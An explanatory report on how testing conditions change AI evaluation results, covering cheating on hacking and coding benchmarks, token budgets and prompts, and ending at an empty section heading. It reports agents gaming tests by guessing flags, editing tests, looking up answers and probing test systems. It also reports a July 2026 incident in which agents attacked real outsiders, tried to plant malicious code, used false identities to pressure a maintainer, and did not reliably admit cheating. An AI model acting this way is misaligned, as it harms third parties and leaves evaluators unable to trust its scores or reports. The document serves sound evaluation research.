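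The effect was larger on CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server. The agent can prove success by causing a specified outcome, such as making the server stop responding. In one case, GPT-4o overloaded the server with random data instead of exploiting the vulnerability. Several models found the same loopholes in a few of the tasks. In a set of only 15 tasks, one loophole that works every time is worth 6.7 percentage points. Blocking websites wouldn't prevent this kind of cheating, because it doesn't need access to the wider internet.

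All these rates are lower bounds, because the review tool may have missed cases. CAISI also found many more attempts than successes. On Cybench, all 14 models it checked for guessing tried to guess at least one flag, and some guessed in most of their attempts at the tasks, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would score their code, but this didn't work because the scoring system restores the original tests first.

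### What CAISI changed

CAISI's old prompts had not ruled out some of this behaviour. The Cybench prompt didn't forbid agents to look up flags or walkthroughs. The CVE-Bench prompt didn't require agents to use the specified vulnerability, yet it restricted outside information so much that they weren't allowed to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new CVE-Bench prompt allows agents to download the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. It also tells agents that causing the attack's intended effect without using the specified vulnerability will count as a failure.

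CAISI looked at how agents used the internet and found that they mostly installed software. Agents in hacking tests also had other legitimate uses for it, such as reading documentation or consulting a public database of factored numbers during cryptography tasks. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline, but to let agents in hacking tests install software packages and visit approved websites.

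Agents can find a test's answers even without internet access. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. Opus 4 searched the history of a SWE-bench project and found later changes, although CAISI found no case of it seeing the official solution to its task. Testers have to remove such files and histories themselves.

For scoring, CAISI was working to adopt a new version of CVE-Bench in which the developers had closed several loopholes. It also recommended that testers enforce their rules after a run. If violations are rare, people can find and discard the affected attempts. If they are common, a second model can check every attempt and mark violations as failures. For programming tasks, CAISI suggested hidden tests so that an agent can't pass by writing code that handles only the examples it has seen.

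The review also revealed a problem with comparisons between testers, because CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other organisations ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that the other testers had published.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 200 attempts, a raw pass rate of 40%. Reviewers find that it copied a published answer in 12 of the 80 passes, or 15%, and count those 12 as failures. The corrected pass rate is 68 out of 200, or 34%, which is also 40% × (1 − 0.15).

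If the reviewers discard the 12 attempts instead, the rate is 68 out of 188, or 36%. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the agent would never have succeeded without the published answer. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its other attempts, which is probably too generous if it looked up answers mainly when it was stuck. The best solution is to block the published answers and repeat the 12 attempts. If the agent then solves five of them, its rate is 73 out of 200, or 36.5%.

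A reader also needs to know whether a cheating rate is a share of passes or of all attempts. In this example, the 12 cases are 15% of the passes but 6% of the attempts. CAISI's figures are shares of all attempts, so a reader can subtract them from a raw pass rate averaged over the same attempts. If all the cheating attempts on CVE-Bench would otherwise have failed, the 4.8% rate means that cheating raised the average score by at least 4.8 points. If the raw average had been 20%, almost a quarter of the passes would have been false.

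### Cheating attempts in AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cases in which a model leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach its goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but every model in the analysis sometimes tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

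| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but they include failed attempts, while CAISI counted only successes. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on how often it cheats. AISI used another model to detect the attempts, and it may have missed some, so these rates are also lower bounds.

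The rate of cheating attempts doesn't measure how much cheating changes a score. GPT-5.4's 67 attempts would have added 14.1 points to its raw pass rate if all of them had worked and it would otherwise have failed those runs. If none had worked, its score would not have risen, and could have fallen, because using tokens on failed attempts left fewer for the real task.

AISI warned that successful cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. To prevent this, its staff manually review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat, but a cheat that reviewers missed would look like an ordinary success. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

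Checking for cheating also takes time, so testers find it harder to deliver reliable results before a model's release. At worst, cheating can invalidate an evaluation. AISI wrote that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model kept looking for a shortcut and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and triggered a security alert.

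### The incident of July 2026

A more serious case came to light on 28 July, a week after AISI published these findings, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

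Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the change. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

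AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The agents hadn't escaped from the test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and the instructions didn't forbid agents from using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain the unauthorised actions, because agents also took them in some runs with correct instructions.

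The incident also showed that internet access can distort a score by letting one attempt affect another. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used these instructions. Measures such as pass@k assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that can read what an earlier one left behind is partly continuing the earlier attempt. A tester could then record a higher success rate in later runs even if the model and its tools hadn't changed.

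AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run and reconsider how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, and staff must justify it in each case. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

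### Does tighter access lower the scores?

New controls on internet access could make scores too low, because the agents lose some legitimate help along with the opportunities to cheat. If the controls block only published solutions and attacks on outsiders, the score falls towards the true one. If they also block a manual or program that a real attacker would use, the score falls below what the model could do in practice. Testers can limit this loss by installing common software in advance and putting copies of documentation inside the closed network.

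Both institutes recognise that restricting agents can make tests less realistic. AISI said it wanted its new controls to "preserve the realism these evaluations need" while restricting agents appropriately. CAISI noted that testing with full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do. It planned to keep monitoring the sites agents tried to reach, which would help it notice when it had blocked something useful.

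Neither statement gives the size of the effect in percentage points. A tester could measure it by running the same agent on the same tasks with open and restricted access, and removing passes due to cheating from both results. After the July incident, the runs with open access would need close supervision. Until then, comparing hacking scores from before and after the changes may understate how much models have improved, because the newer models had less help. Any successful cheating that reviewers missed in the older tests would also make the improvement look smaller.

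Restrictions clearly haven't kept all scores low. In December 2026, two months after AISI announced its new controls, it reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Wider access couldn't have raised the newer models' perfect scores, so those scores can't be used to tell whether the controls hurt performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might have scored above zero with wider access, but only further runs with different levels of access could measure that.

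## How much did a larger token budget change the results?

A token limit stops an agent whether or not it was making progress. Raising the limit helps only if the agent can use the extra tokens well, and for a long time most agents couldn't. In METR's tests of March 2024, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens because agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. This began to change with models released in November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026.

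### Fifty million tokens on hacking tasks

AISI carried out the March study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each tested models from November 2025 and older ones on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit in its 2025 experiment with two hacking scaffolds. Irregular limited turns instead of tokens, allowing 1,000 per attempt. Attempts this long exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so AISI used context compaction and Irregular used a similar method.

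Success rates rose with the budget for old and new models, but the newer ones gained more and kept gaining up to larger budgets. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, no model succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard for all of the models. The average success rate may have risen by less than 8 percentage points, because a model could solve such a task in one attempt and fail in the others.

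The long attempts were fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. Such tests become expensive because they require many runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 for a single model.

AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold. The old and new models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them must come largely from the models. But a scaffold without compaction might have shown no late successes. Improving the scaffold can also substitute for increasing the budget, and vice versa. At a 25% success rate, for example, AISI's improvements to its hacking agent in 2025 had almost the same effect as an eightfold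 increase in the budget.

There were enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. With more runs, the curves could shift and flatten at different points.

### What each extra point costs

In AISI's tests, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrated what this could mean with a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, which is log₂(25) = 4.64 doublings. The gain is therefore 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 points per doubling:

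| Token budget | Success rate of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while the doubling from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million extra for the same 5.4-point gain. To reach 50% success, the model would need another 3.7 doublings, to about 660 million tokens. If a government had set its risk threshold at 20%, this model would score far below it with 2 million tokens but cross it at about 14 million.

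Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic axis for tokens, which shows this pattern as a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a line means exponentially rising costs, which computer scientists often take as a sign that a problem is intractable. This is a good reason to doubt that spending more will be enough to reach very high success rates. Security is still a concern because the costs start so low. If the price of an attempt rises in proportion to its token limit, three more doublings of the limit would raise the cost of AISI's average run from $10 to $80, which many attackers could afford.

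The straight-line trend may also flatten at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It reports that all the systems kept producing better solutions up to the largest budget, but that beyond a certain point each doubling helped less than the one before. A tester who extends a straight line from runs with small budgets could therefore overestimate what a run with a large one would achieve.

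In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a later paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, AISI researchers Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied individual tasks instead of averages to find out what produces the line. They found that successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, on a logarithmic scale. An agent's chance of solving a given task therefore stays low until the budget approaches the amount the task needs, then climbs quickly and levels off.

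Averaging many such steps can produce a straight line. For example, an agent might always solve each of ten tasks once it has enough tokens. The easiest task needs 100,000 tokens, and the requirement doubles with each task up to 51.2 million. Each doubling of the budget then adds one solved task, or ten percentage points. A tester would record 50% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 90% with 50 million. If the set lacked the two tasks that need between 10 million and 50 million tokens, the curve would be flat over that range, even though the agent would be the same. The gain from a larger budget therefore depends partly on which tasks the tester chose.

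This makes it hard to predict the results of long runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from older models' results which additional tasks a new model will solve. But short runs can still rank models. A statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could tell successive generations of AI models apart. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation allowed up to 26.75 billion, with five attempts of up to 50 million tokens at each of 107 tasks.

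### The same approach on seven benchmarks

The March study covered only hacking. To find out whether larger budgets help elsewhere, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five other benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, practical tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, repairs and additions to real software projects
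- FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), expert questions from many subjects
- HealthBench, medical conversations that a second model grades with criteria written by doctors.

The six models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All ran in the same ReAct scaffold with compaction. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without, and could submit again after a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one cyber range, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models. Only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks.

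They compared their own large budgets with the largest budgets other testers usually allow on each benchmark. The gains below are averages across the six models, with the reported spread after the ± sign. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in percentage points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
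| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling an already large budget hardly helped. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mostly because the budget grew by less than half a doubling. The TerminalBench score rose almost as fast per doubling as the FrontierMath score, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

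The spreads for FrontierMath and HLE are nearly as large as the gains. An attempt counted as a success once it produced a correct answer, so no model's score could fall as the budget grew. The wide spreads therefore suggest that some models gained much more than 12 points and others very little. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. On HLE, part of the gain came from correct answers that followed feedback on wrong ones. Without feedback, the gain was 8.3 points.

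HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger budget barely helped. Raising the token limit more than 600-fold added a third of a point, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the grading model may have been unable to detect further improvement, or that the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task. The choice of tasks can also keep scores flat. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that more tokens add little when the tasks are too easy, and that an agent rarely finds a correct answer at any budget when they are all too hard.

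On the hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models that attempted the 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This fits the contrast between hacking and HealthBench, but it fits HLE less well. The models had no tools on either HealthBench or HLE, yet their HLE scores still rose, even when they weren't told which answers were wrong.

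### How a 1-point gain and a 25% gain can both be right

The small gains on software seem to conflict with another figure from July. Describing the same research, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

Most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from their starting budgets. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is measured from 7.3 million tokens, so it leaves out what the agents gained between 1 million and 7.3 million. On SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons don't overlap, since one ends at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million. Together, they show that scores rise a good deal up to about 10 million tokens and then, on SWE-Bench Pro, barely rise further.

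The two figures probably also use different units. In the same sentence, AISI gave a gain of about 22% for mathematical and academic tasks. This can hardly mean percentage points, because McFadyen and colleagues found average gains of less than 12 points on both FrontierMath and HLE over the same or wider ranges. A relative increase would fit, because the models' average score on FrontierMath rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, from about 51% to 62.5%, which is a relative increase of about 23%.

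If the 25% for software is also relative and applies to TerminalBench alone, the average score of 65.7% there with 10 million tokens implies about 53% with 1 million. That gain of 13 points averages four points per doubling of the budget, compared with 2.8 at the top of the range, so the gain from each doubling shrinks, but slowly.

It is debatable which of the two starting points better represents ordinary testing. The public TerminalBench rules limit the time for each task, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, rather than the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their own agents had used about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens by those times, and they measured the gain from the top of that range. But half of the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so for many tasks a public test stops the agent much nearer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million, and the 13-point gain is the better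 guide to what such a test misses.

Readers of published scores often can't make this correction. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 descriptions of how developers and other testers had run these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Readers also can't compare the study's scores directly with published ones, because the study used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and followed different rules.

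### More tasks, or the same tasks more often?

A newer model can score higher than an older one at the same large budget for several reasons. McFadyen and colleagues separated three:

- reach, the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two attempts, which rules out a single lucky success
- reliability, how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach
- efficiency, how many tokens of its own output it needs to solve those tasks.

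They estimated how each of these changed from the oldest model tested to the newest, on tasks of average difficulty. The first two columns of the table are in percentage points. The third is a percentage, converted from their estimate on a logarithmic scale.

| Task set | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
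| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

With a larger token budget, reach improved on every task set, and reliability improved on all but one. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach improved mostly on the harder tasks. The FrontierMath gains look large, but those estimates again depend on only 12 problems.

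Efficiency is harder to compare, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks among them, the newest models needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, a smaller saving than the 75% in the table.

A fixed token limit can hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, as AISI argued in July. Newer models finish the same tasks with fewer tokens, which alone would make a small budget less limiting over time. But they also solve new tasks, some of which need a large budget.

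Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but McFadyen and colleagues found little or no such trend on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. According to AISI, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes an agent more tokens. AISI found the smallest number of tokens any model had used to solve each of 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. That number rose with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The tasks themselves seem to require a certain amount of work, since wasteful agents alone can't explain a rise in the minimum.

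AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These examples fit the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 better if human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7, so that an hour-long task needs about 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task (60^(1/0.7)). If tokens instead grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, the hour-long task needs only 18 to 60 times as many (60^0.7 to 60^1), not the hundreds or thousands of times as many in AISI's examples. Either way, a fixed budget runs out on long tasks while short ones still get a full attempt.

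This is only a tendency, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports an exception. The institute had six hacking tasks that it expected to take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six. Experts had timed themselves on only some of the tasks, so AISI relied on estimates for the rest.

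A low token limit can hide what models are able to do. In The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, an agent must complete a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks by any model.

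AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. By May, according to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

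Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget, and a model that finishes 30% of the time would fail all five about one time in six (0.7⁵). AISI never ran the oldest two, GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7, beyond 10 million tokens, so the results don't show whether a larger budget would have helped them.

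It is also uncertain how much a larger budget would improve the best models' results. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further with more. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer version and found that it levelled off before the token limit, at an average number of steps that was high but below the full 32. Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off at a much lower point, probably because it had reached the limit of its skill.

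Some tasks need far more than 100 million tokens. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. A human engineer would have needed weeks for the same work.

### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

If a token limit makes agents fail mainly on long tasks, it will also shorten their measured time horizons. AISI defines a model's horizon on hacking tasks as the task length at which the model would succeed in 80% of attempts, and estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. AISI reported that Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, the institute had estimated that the horizon of the best models at the same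 budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

In July, AISI calculated the time horizons again with different token limits. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. The horizon of one recent model, which AISI did not name, rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

METR (2026) describes two common ways results grow with spending: each doubling of the budget either adds a fixed amount to the result, as with the hacking success rates, or multiplies it by a fixed factor. The second pattern may suit time horizons better, since they aren't capped at 100%. If the growth from two hours to 14 followed this pattern, each doubling of the token budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.6. METR argues that in both cases a score at one fixed level of spending is a poor measure if results are still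 improving at that level.

The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon only sevenfold, so the token limit per hour of human work roughly tripled, from 1.25 million to 3.6 million. Most of the increase in budget therefore matched the increase in task length, and the rest allowed more tokens per hour of work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing these two reasons for rising costs. An agent that uses more tokens because its task is longer may still be cheap compared with the person who would otherwise do the work, but one that needs ever more tokens per hour of human work will eventually become too expensive to be useful.

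The models also seemed to be improving faster when tested with the larger budget. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, according to AISI. The same ratio would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6). This is only an illustration, because the 4.7 months came from a longer period. If the faster trend held, a government would have much less time to prepare its defences than a 4.7-month doubling time would allow.

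The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's hacking set took an expert 12 hours, so unless the institute had added longer ones by July, the estimate is longer than any task it had tested. The long end of the curve depended on only six tasks. AISI had also written that, without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons.

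The two-hour figure is also puzzling because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview solved nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more within the same limit. The curve may be fitted to every task, so that failures on shorter ones lower the estimate. The figure could also describe the trend across several leading models rather than the best of them.

AISI knew that the limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what the models could do. It kept the limit so that results would stay comparable over time, and because the models would otherwise have solved too many tasks for the test to distinguish between them. A low limit makes old tasks hard again, but the test then partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens.

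Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, set a similar limit of 2 million tokens and found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks of roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated that the length of tasks models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Its horizons aren't directly comparable with AISI's, which require 80% success, because models can handle longer tasks if they have to succeed only half the time. But if those models respond to extra tokens as the ones in AISI's tests did, the three-hour figure also underestimates what they could do for an attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens.

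## How much did prompts, feedback and repeated attempts change the results?

In the published government tests, better-worded prompts made little difference to agents' scores, but feedback and repeated attempts sometimes raised them by 20 points or more. A prompt can suggest a method, give an example or encourage the agent to keep going. After the agent answers, the tester can tell it whether the answer was right and let it try again.

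### Early experience with prompts

AISI worked on prompts for simple question-and-answer tests before it published much about agents. In September 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that the best techniques differed from model to model. Some models responded well to worked examples in the prompt, while others were sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so AISI tuned each model separately. The paper also points out that a tester who puts the answer in the prompt as a hint can get a score of 100%, but that this score doesn't show how the model handles new questions.

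In July 2025, AISI wrote that elicitation methods were still often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Neither document reports how many points a better prompt adds, and AISI's work on its hacking agent didn't isolate the effect of the prompts either.

### The joint testing exercise

A group of governments isolated the effect of prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies, announced a joint exercise on agents in July 2025 and published the full report in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and AISI led the hacking tests. The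 participants aimed more to learn how to test agents than to measure these particular models.

AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, Model E and Model F. They used the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from InterCode. In the standard set-up, each model tried every task ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for bash and Python. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

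The prompt experiment compared the standard prompt with two others, all at a temperature of 1.0. One added chain-of-thought instructions, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. The table gives average success rates.

| Prompt | Model E, InterCode | Model F, InterCode | Model E, Cybench | Model F, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
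| Chain of thought | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% | not given |
| Step by step, with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The standard prompt did best in every comparison, so the results give no sign that either new prompt helped. However, the prompt had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to all the variations in the exercise. The largest drop was 5.7 points, for Model F on InterCode with the worked example. Its success rate there had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between attempts, so the average of ten attempts has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points (5.5/√10). The drop may therefore be real for those tasks.

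The prompts did change how the agents behaved. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts with the standard prompt and in 30–33% with the chain-of-thought prompt, but giving up less often didn't lead to more successes. Model E wrote about 20% more messages in its successful attempts with either new prompt than with the standard one. Wording can affect other kinds of behaviour too. AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is.

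These results cover only two models and two alternative prompts, which the testers picked after trying several on Model E. Another prompt might still help, especially on a stronger model, but the results give some reason to doubt that general advice to reason carefully adds much to a competent prompt.

A mistake in a prompt can do more harm than these variations did. One InterCode task told the agent to use a file called `encrypt.txt`, but the file was actually named `encrypt.py`. Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts directly to this error. It lowered the score on that task by 40 points, but the score on the whole benchmark by only half a point.

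When a model does the scoring, the wording of its prompt can also change a score even if the agent stays the same. In the tests on fraud and leaks, the judge's first prompt listed only ways for an agent to fail, and some successful outcomes were still labeled as failures. The testers rewrote the prompt to define both passes and failures. France also tried a judge prompt that left out a question whose answer the testers already knew.

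### Temperature, tools and tokens in the same exercise

Temperature affected the two hacking agents differently. On InterCode, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try 142% more distinct actions, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because Model F's other settings already limited it to the 64 most likely next tokens, and among those to the ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models' names, but its charts and detailed analysis show that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature.

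South Korea varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect. That test measured whether an agent acted safely, not how skilled it was, and its highest temperature was lower than the highest in the hacking tests. Because models react so differently, Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks before a full evaluation.

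The exercise also compared the same agents with and without a tool, which AISI's biology tests did not do. Removing either the bash tool or the Python tool had no significant effect on success. But both programs remained installed on the computer, so an agent without the bash tool could still run bash commands from Python, and vice versa. The prompt still listed the missing tool, and agents sometimes tried to call it. On InterCode, Model E used 604 million more tokens without the Python tool and Model F used 372 million more, or about 760,000 and 470,000 more per attempt, over ten attempts at each of 79 tasks. With a lower token limit, an agent might have run out before it finished.

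Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had reached the 2.5-million limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly repeated plans that had already failed. This fits AISI's finding that older models gain less from large token budgets.

Repeated attempts mattered much more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks (57%) in some of its ten attempts but not all, and Model E did so on 39 tasks (49%). On such tasks, pass@10 is higher than the average success rate. Ten attempts gave only a slightly more precise estimate of that average than five.

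### Telling an agent that it can do better

In June 2026, an experiment outside government found that giving agents new information in a prompt had a large effect. Each agent had to write instructions for a second model that composed poems. A third model scored the poems according to preferences that the agent didn't know, and the agent could request only a limited number of scores. The researchers told some agents that the preferences were learnable, that near-perfect results were possible, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best because 9 was achievable.

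This information raised GPT-5.5's final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale when up to 1,000 scores were available. It also helped Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers combined it with advice on how to search and allowed 10,000 scores, Opus used fewer scores than before but about 1.3 times as many tokens, apparently spending more effort on analysing each result.

Encouragement alone worked less well. A long instruction to try hard brought no improvement. In another version, the scaffold sent the agent a message to keep working after every submission. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of useful ideas or could not improve further, with more than half of its allowance left on average.

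The experiment shows that an agent may stop early because it underestimates what is possible, and a tester could mistake this for a lack of skill. But the prompt also gave the agent information about the task that an ordinary user might not have. A capture-the-flag task already implies that a flag exists, so telling the agent that success is possible would probably add less.

### Submitting another answer

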